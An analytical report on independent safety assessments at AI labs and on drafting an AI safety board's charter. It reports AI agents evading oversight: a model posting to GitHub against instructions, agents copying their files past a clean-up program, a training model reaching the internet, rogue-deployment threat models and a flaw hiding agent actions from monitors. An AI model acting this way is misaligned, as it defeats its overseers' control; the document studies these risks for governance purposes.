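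As described, the agreements cover only part of the accord's controls, which address cybersecurity, biological threats and chemical threats as well as alignment. All four assessments are about alignment and the monitoring of models, so the board would not learn from them whether OpenAI's safeguards against biological weapons work. Other outsiders may be checking those safeguards, since OpenAI says it will keep working with several third parties.

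### Slack, approved colleagues and attestations

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She probably meant Apollo and Transluce, because OpenAI's descriptions of those two mention researchers who can provide context. She also objected that none of the assessors could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other.

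Access to Slack matters because assessors can only ask about things they know exist. A request for "records of monitoring failures" will produce whatever somebody filed under that heading, but not an engineer's message to a colleague that the monitor "was being weird again." There are decent arguments for keeping outsiders out, since the messages will also include legal advice, customers' problems and people's medical appointments. Staff who knew that outsiders were reading might also have their frank conversations somewhere else. OpenAI could exclude private messages and still open the channels where engineers discuss safety tests.

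The limit on interviews may be worse. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but asking helps only when the assessor already knows whom to ask for, and the most useful witness may be someone who wants to speak without a manager finding out.

Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

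*An engineer at Larkspur tells an assessor that the monitors were off for a week in March. The assessor looks for the logs and finds that nobody kept them. Larkspur declines to attest. The public report says that the company declined to confirm one statement about monitoring. Larkspur had approved four people for interviews, and its managers have a fairly good idea which of them it was.*

The rule has some merit, because employees can be wrong and a company shouldn't have to read a misheard remark about itself in a public report. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is also valuable, although it offers little protection to the employee. It works like the qualified opinion of an accountant who couldn't get into a warehouse.

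Another gap, which thezvi points out, is that under the published terms none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He regards checking this as an evaluator's primary job. Apollo could discover that a model had tried to disable its monitoring, but nobody is assigned to find out whether OpenAI then did what its Preparedness Framework requires. Transluce's second assessment would come closest, if it goes ahead.

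OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expected to "deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learned. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing.

The lack of a standard explains why a first attempt might be clumsy, but not why the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to know what its own employees can see. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, recalled hearing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week. Since Altman had already promised more, he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He said nobody had a good answer.

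Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at Encode, took a milder view, calling METR's scope extremely narrow but the four collaborations reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not decide so much of what outsiders investigate. Every assessment described in this section, including the useful ones, would fail that standard.

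### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In a statement quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". People familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

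The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that a manager told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that he was being fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

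Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni thinks OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

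On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders responded in a note that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They would not say what the further breach was, because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. In the same note, which Financial Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said OpenAI was finalising its contracts with outside assessors, which it announced five weeks later.

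Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence of a serious leak that it can't describe without repeating it, and no company could host outsiders if its staff shared whatever they liked with them. But on the researchers' account, OpenAI dismissed the people who dealt most closely with METR and never told Korbak what he had done wrong. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, "given OpenAI’s track record", which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence about this case.

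The effect on assessors is easier to judge because it doesn't depend on which account is true. OpenAI's remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs after contact with an outside safety group, but they don't know what contact was allowed. An approved list helps a little, because the people on it know they may talk, but it doesn't help an employee who isn't on it and has noticed something alarming.

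### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic published its terms for METR in October, and they are broader than OpenAI's. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Naming those teams resolves the ambiguity of "employee-like". Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

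Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models stay off limits. The first two exclusions are normal, but the exclusion of architecture is harder to assess because a model's design can affect whether anyone can read its reasoning, which was Korbak's concern at OpenAI. Apollo's contract covers relevant code, so Apollo might see more of a model's design at OpenAI than METR can at Anthropic, despite having much less freedom in other respects.

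METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's independence, since a bank doesn't choose its regulator and can't end the inspections.

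Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to NDTV. Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. The third tier adds employee-like access, which only METR has.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterwards. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is to test and attack models. Anthropic has also been in talks with Hugging Face.

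A lab with such tiers could mislead people by announcing that it has many independent evaluators when most need permission to publish. Anthropic has at least made the differences public, so readers can see that SecureBio is in the first tier and treat its favourable reviews more cautiously than METR's.

Anthropic's evaluators also have to be independent of the company. They must not, for example, own its shares or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR's *Featured Research* page says it accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. It can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The labs therefore have little financial hold over METR, but METR still needs them to grant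 it access.

### How METR's access changed over a year

METR's early work at Anthropic was mostly reviewing documents the company had written. For a review in October 2025, METR received internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. In the spring of 2026, it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger from models that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence including five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published the original review alongside the updated one, which anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its report.

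Anthropic had set the question in these reviews, since it had written the argument that METR was checking. METR chose the question for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside a lab could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their written reasoning, along with a wide range of private information about how it used and monitored the models.

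METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. The assessment covered whole companies at a fixed time, regardless of model releases, so no lab could avoid it by keeping a model internal.

The labs could redact their own private information but had no right to approve the public report. METR disclosed redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. The labs could also withdraw without the public finding out, at any point before they approved the use of their private information. A fifth lab could have joined in February, disliked what METR found and withdrawn without being named in the report. Nothing suggests that this happened, but under these rules the public would not have been told.

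METR is unusually candid about how its need for good relations with the labs affected its work. It says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Most auditors would drop a claim they couldn't defend, but avoiding comparisons is a greater loss because a reader who learns that one of four labs has weak monitoring would want to know which one.

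The summer pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, and CNA reports that both had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI later told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

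OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October. They let OpenAI redact sensitive information from the summary and could not independently disclose those redactions. Keeping the full report private was sensible, since a list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would help an attacker or a model evade it. But a reader of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed a technical detail or an embarrassing conclusion. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

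The pilot was separate from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI allowed six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that the investigators first had only two days and were then invited back twice. The time limit also restricted the scope of the investigation, even if OpenAI withheld no files. The investigators had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say have much worse judgement than human researchers.

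| | Frontier Risk Report | OpenAI pilot | Study of AI research at Anthropic | Embedded work at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 16 February to 16 March | 21 July to 11 August | 12 August to 29 October | Announced in October |
| Main access | Best internal models at four labs; private information on their use | Code, documentation, some technical staff | Unreleased models' scores, data on training and computing power, interviews | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams |
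| Company's control over publication | Could withdraw early; could redact its own information | Broad summary only; could redact | Could redact non-public information | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Could METR disclose redactions? | Yes; did so only if highly relevant | Not independently | Yes, in general terms | Yes, and can contest them |

### The November report on Anthropic

METR's study of AI research at Anthropic shows what deep access can achieve and how much of that redaction can undo. Anthropic invited METR to check whether AI was speeding up its own research. In its August risk report, Anthropic had said that its models were not yet speeding up research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes that threshold as two years' progress in one.

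METR published its findings on 5 November after 11 weeks of work. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called this figure very uncertain. It also warned that the index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to check, and may exaggerate the real improvement.

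METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that someone with only the public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump. An outside evaluator with three weeks and access only to public models could have reached the wrong conclusion about the company even if every test was done correctly.

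Some of the inside information was less valuable. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and a speedup for one person doesn't mean an equal speedup for the company. If OpenAI opened its Slack to assessors, as some critics want, they would probably find a good deal of similar material.

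Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR said in the report that readers therefore have to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Readers can see the test scores that suggest an acceleration, but they can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure or the analysis of what might slow progress down.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

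This is a better argument than most companies have for secrecy. It is also convenient for a company about to sell shares, and an outsider can't tell which part of the secrecy protects the public and which protects Anthropic's lead. In Anthropic's favour, it removed evidence but kept METR's conclusion that the company's research was accelerating sharply, which was unwelcome because its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

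McCandlish also said the study began well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them. It therefore does not test the October terms, under which Anthropic should have less room to redact. If Anthropic redacts as much evidence from a later METR report under those terms, the "narrowly defined" categories will have proved fairly broad in practice.

The study didn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed it. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis of where it stood. METR can publish its disagreement, but Anthropic still makes the decisions about the threshold and the stronger security that goes with it.

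## Arguments for narrow jurisdiction, and ways to draft it

A limit on an oversight body can help it do its job or mainly protect the people it oversees, and the wording alone often doesn't show which. For example, a rule that keeps a safety board out of personnel decisions may spare it a lot of irrelevant work, or it may stop it from asking why the company dismissed its safety staff.

One way to tell whether a jurisdictional limit divides the work or protects managers is to ask who can take up the matters it excludes. The limit divides the work if someone independent of the managers concerned can do so, but if only those managers can, it protects them, even if nobody intended that.

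### A short agenda or a short charter

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists six jobs a board could have: advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles, and hearing from whistleblowers. A small board that tried to do all six would probably do most of them badly, because members tend to be part-time. The former ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had only two official meetings a year. A wide remit can also make a company's own teams less careful. Schuett and colleagues warn that teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board to do it.

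This is a good argument for a short agenda, but a weaker one for a short charter. Internal auditors check a company's controls and report directly to its directors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that they can cover the whole organisation, while a plan approved by the directors sets out what they will examine over the next year or so. They typically audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two or three years, and they can change the plan during the year if the risks change.

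A safety board could plan its work the same way. If it had to, it could take up a postponed subject immediately, but not one its charter excludes.

### Who answers for the company

Directors are responsible for the company, so if an outside board could block a product, they would have to answer for a decision they hadn't made. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that such a board would itself need oversight. The law may also restrict how much power a company can hand over.

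That is a convincing reason not to give outsiders the final say on everything. It has little force against a committee of directors like OpenAI's, whose members already share the responsibility. Even for outsiders, Schuett and colleagues offer a milder solution than removing subjects from the board's jurisdiction: let the directors overrule the board by the same majority the board reached. If two-thirds of the board votes to block a launch, two-thirds of the directors have to vote to go ahead. The directors stay responsible and have to go on record with their decision.

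If a decision is outside a safety board's jurisdiction, the chief executive may make it rather than the directors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies and found a board-level committee overseeing risk at only three. Nine companies scored 10% or less on this measure, and in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to proceed. A low score may only mean that the company's published framework doesn't describe its arrangements. But a company that argues for a narrow safety board because directors must make the final decision should be able to show that its directors actually make it.

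### A standard to test against

Auditors need a standard to judge the company against. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which assess whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough.

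Compliance is much easier to establish than adequacy. Suppose the framework of Larkspur, the invented lab, promises to "test monitors regularly". A reviewer can translate this into specific controls, such as testing every monitor once a month, recording the result and repairing any fault within a week, and then check each one. Two competent reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about adequacy, and Larkspur couldn't know in advance how to satisfy either.

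It makes sense for a compliance review to reach a narrow conclusion, but that doesn't justify showing the reviewer less evidence or stopping the reviewer from mentioning that the framework omits a subject. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria instead of just validating the company's.

When there is no agreed standard, the company being assessed may write one. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before publication, which is reasonable for an exploitable security flaw. The four areas are a useful proposal, but outsiders shouldn't treat the company's own list as the limit of what they may examine.

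### Fewer readers

Every additional reader of a secret could leak it. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers all kinds of third parties, so it is little evidence of how risky reviewers are. The paper recommends precautions from other sensitive industries, such as logging which files a reviewer opens, dividing the work so that no reviewer sees everything, and providing escorts and secure reading rooms.

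OpenAI used some of these precautions in its summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research. According to CNA, the two visiting researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions. Keeping the researchers out would have protected some secrets, but someone else would have had to find both flaws.

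Secrecy justifies rules about who reads what, and where, but it rarely justifies removing a subject from an auditor's jurisdiction altogether. For the most sensitive material, Gomez and colleagues describe an arrangement in which only the company's own chief auditor sees the evidence, and outside specialists rely on validated answers. The specialists then have to trust a company employee, and they should disclose this in their report.

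### Stopping quickly and restarting slowly

The argument from speed is very strong in an emergency. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet in September 2026, monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* adds that an automatic safety switch failed, so staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

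Waiting for a committee could only have slowed this down. Meta's Oversight Board, for instance, must normally give its members two days' notice of a remote meeting and eight weeks' notice of an in-person one, though it can move faster in an imminent emergency.

This is a good reason to leave emergency stops to staff, but not restarts. OpenAI's pause after the September incident lasted several days, long enough for a board to consider whether to restart. Requiring the board's consent would delay each restart somewhat, so the rule should cover only escapes and damage, not every test that freezes.

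### Overreach

A board with open-ended powers might start ruling on questions where its members have no special authority, such as whether the company should work with the military. It could then lose the support it would need to stop a dangerous model. Ben & Jerry's independent directors came close to this in their dispute with Unilever, which eventually bypassed them.

The best-known failures among AI boards had other causes. Google closed an external advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. Nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned in 2022 because the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Axon's next board had the narrower job of giving feedback on a limited number of products.

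Neither case involved overreach, but that isn't strong evidence that overreach is unlikely, because in 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's. Before removing any subjects from the board's jurisdiction, a company that fears overreach could require the board to give written reasons and let the directors override its decisions.

### Telling the limits apart

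Each useful limit has a version that looks similar but gives control to the people under review.

| Limit on | Version that helps the body | Version that protects those it oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | The board leaves routine faults to another team but can take one up | The board may not look at faults |
| Evidence | Reviewers read sensitive files on site, and the company logs what they open | Managers select the files |
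| Interviews | Reviewers follow rules on confidential material | Managers choose whom reviewers may meet |
| Reviewers | The company can object to a reviewer for stated reasons, such as a job at a rival | The company can reject anyone |
| Publication | The company can remove details that would help an attacker | The company can remove conclusions |

Some arrangements in the right-hand column already exist. OpenAI chooses which staff some assessors may interview and can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Homewood and colleagues recommend vetting reviewers much as a company vets new employees, so approving team members may be harmless, provided OpenAI has to give a reason when it rejects somebody.

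### Lists, purposes and new risks

The simplest charter contains a closed list of subjects, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Staff know what to send to the board, and the company can predict which decisions will have to wait. But the list doesn't cover new kinds of harm, such as Larkspur's chatbot encouraging eating disorders. A list of decisions can also leave gaps. Schuett and colleagues point out that other people can misuse published research, but a charter that lists only model releases wouldn't cover a research paper.

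A purpose clause states the aim instead: "The board may review any decision that could materially increase the risk of serious harm." This covers both the chatbot and the paper. But engineers have to guess what "materially" means, and depending on how confident they are, they might refer every decision to the board or none.

Unclear rules can also silence people. After their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues wrote about the rules on working with outsiders that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Staff who don't know whether they may approach a safety board are likely to keep quiet too. This is an argument for clear jurisdiction, which doesn't have to be narrow.

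A residual clause combines the two approaches by ending the list with "and any other risk of similar severity". Lawyers often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the listed items. If all the items are weapons, the chatbot may still be excluded. The charter can prevent this by stating that the list doesn't limit the general words. The company loses some predictability, but it could regain some if subjects the board added lapsed after a year unless the directors confirmed them.

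### Opening a case and settling doubts

The power to act on its own initiative is of little use to a board that can't call its own meetings. Schuett and colleagues note that a board that can hold special meetings only at the company's request couldn't respond adequately to an emergency. If its quorum is also too high, it will tend to do nothing. A better rule would let any two members call a meeting.

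The board also has to learn that there is something to discuss, and managers can deliver information late or hide the important part in a long document. Schuett and colleagues expect internal auditors and outside reviewers to be the most objective sources, but advise boards to cross-check what they hear. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a focused review after an unexpected event takes six to eight weeks and provides limited assurance.

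Such a review should examine working systems as well as paperwork. Before its 2017 breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

The main drawback of own-initiative power is that answering the board's questions takes time, often from the engineers who would otherwise fix the problem. Gomez and colleagues warn that overly frequent audits can cause "assurance fatigue". A yearly limit on inquiries, with an exception for serious incidents, would make the board choose carefully without putting any subject off limits.

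Any charter will produce doubtful cases, so it should specify who decides them and what happens in the meantime. A clause might read, "The board may treat a doubtful matter as within its jurisdiction until the directors decide otherwise, which they must do within ten days." The interim rule may matter more than the final decision, because if managers can proceed during the dispute, the launch may be over before anyone rules on it. Letting the board hold the launch prevents this, but it will sometimes delay the company by up to ten days over a matter outside the board's jurisdiction.

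A duty to record exclusions is much less burdensome. Whoever keeps a matter from the board writes down what it was and why, and the chair receives the list every month. The list would show patterns that no single entry reveals, such as five "minor updates" in a row. But people may fill it with stock phrases, especially if the company's lawyers point out that the entries could become evidence in court. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees among the risks of outside reviews, and requiring written explanations could also lead employees to censor themselves.

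### Widening, narrowing and admitting gaps

An incident can show that a board approved something on a false assumption. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the assumptions behind them and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. A charter could treat board approvals the same way. NDTV Profit quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case for the September training run "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Under an automatic widening clause, an approval based on that safety case would have lapsed when the model got online. For a set period, such as the next 90 days, the board would also have reviewed every other test that relied on the same assumption.

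The clause gives staff a reason to avoid calling anything an incident, so its trigger should be a factual event, such as an agent reaching a system outside its test environment, rather than a judgement about severity. Such events may be common, and if a developer had as many losses of control as OpenAI reported to California, the 90-day periods could overlap until the exception became permanent. A shorter period, or one that covers only tests with the same weakness, would help.

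Reducing a board's powers should be harder than expanding them. A charter could set a minimum notice period for reductions, such as 30 days, which OpenAI's agreement with California does not. The company would have to notify both the board and somebody outside the company, even when it cuts the board's powers indirectly, for example by redefining "frontier model". But a company that can't easily take back a power may hesitate to grant it. One-year trials of new powers would reduce this problem, as long as the company couldn't keep renewing them to avoid the notice rule.

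Finally, the board or auditor can publish what it did not examine. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo Research's promise that its reports on OpenAI will include "questions we couldn't assess". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published before the work was finished, describes what the group plans to assess, what it expects to publish and the conditions its staff will work under. Readers can later compare the plan with the report and ask about anything missing.

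Statements of what was not checked take little effort to write, but an attacker can use them to find weaknesses nobody has looked for. A general description usually avoids this. For example, "We did not test the security of stored models" reveals little about how to steal one. These statements can also grow into pages of boilerplate, so they are most useful when they cover only what a reader would otherwise assume somebody had checked.

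### One restart under three charters

At 2 a.m. on a Monday, AI agents in an internal test at Larkspur crash a storage server that other teams use. Staff stop the test within an hour. By Wednesday the engineers have replaced the server and found that the agents filled it with copies of their files. The research director wants to resume on Thursday. Nobody has yet read the logs, which show that the agents were trying to get around a clean-up program when they copied their files to a server they weren't supposed to reach.

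Suppose all three charters let Larkspur's board demand information, require safeguards or order a halt on any matter within its jurisdiction, and differ only in what that jurisdiction covers.

**Charter A: "The board approves every public release."** The board does not learn of the crash that week. It may read about it months later, after the tests have finished, if somebody mentions it in the file for the model's launch. The board could then delay the launch.

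OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2026, when it paused internal deployment of an experimental model that kept trying to get around its restrictions. The model had posted publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, although it had been told to use only Slack. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed limited internal use, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*. A board with charter A would have had no say in the pause or the restart.

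**Charter B: "The board reviews decisions on development and deployment that management refers to it."** This covers the restart, but the research director decides whether to refer it. She may not, because servers crash often, she thinks she knows the cause, and she wants her results. If she refers it on Wednesday, the board can ask for the logs and set conditions; otherwise, charter B works no better than charter A.

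The review process that OpenAI describes has a similar weakness, although its committee can also demand reports for itself.

**Charter C adds two sentences to charter B: "The board may take up any matter on its own initiative. Staff must notify the chair within 24 hours when an agent damages a system or reaches one outside its test."** Staff notify the chair by 2 a.m. on Tuesday. She asks why the agents could reach a shared server, and the board meets on Wednesday evening to review the logs. It orders Larkspur, before resuming the test, to cut off the agents' access to the server and show that its monitors can detect hidden copies. Larkspur's other tests continue. The test restarts the following Tuesday, five days late.

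| | Charter A | Charter B | Charter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the board learns | Possibly a line in a launch file | What the research director refers | The crash, then whatever it asks for |
| When | Months later, or never | Wednesday, or never | By 2 a.m. on Tuesday |
| What it can order about the restart | Nothing | Safeguards or a halt, if she refers it | Safeguards or a halt |
| Main cost | Risks in internal tests go unreviewed | The person who wants to restart controls the review | Delays, and notices about harmless events |

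The board's order under charter C is fairly restrained. Even the most demanding approach that Homewood and colleagues suggest would delay only certain actions, and only until the company complies in key areas. OpenAI set itself comparable conditions in September, but it also judged whether it had met them. It would confirm that it had closed the gap in its network controls, and attack the system again to look for other gaps. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. The question of who approves a restart will therefore keep coming up.

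Charter C gives staff 24 hours to notify the chair but still doesn't stop them from restarting the test after six hours. One more sentence would close this gap: "The test may not resume until the board has had two working days to consider the notice." The other weakness is harder to fix by drafting.

*Larkspur's chair receives nineteen incident notices in the first month. Eighteen concern full disks. The nineteenth reads "Agent test, storage issue, resolved", and it arrives on a Friday afternoon. She files it with the others.*

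A form with questions about which systems the agents had reached and whether anyone had read the logs would have given her a reason to call.
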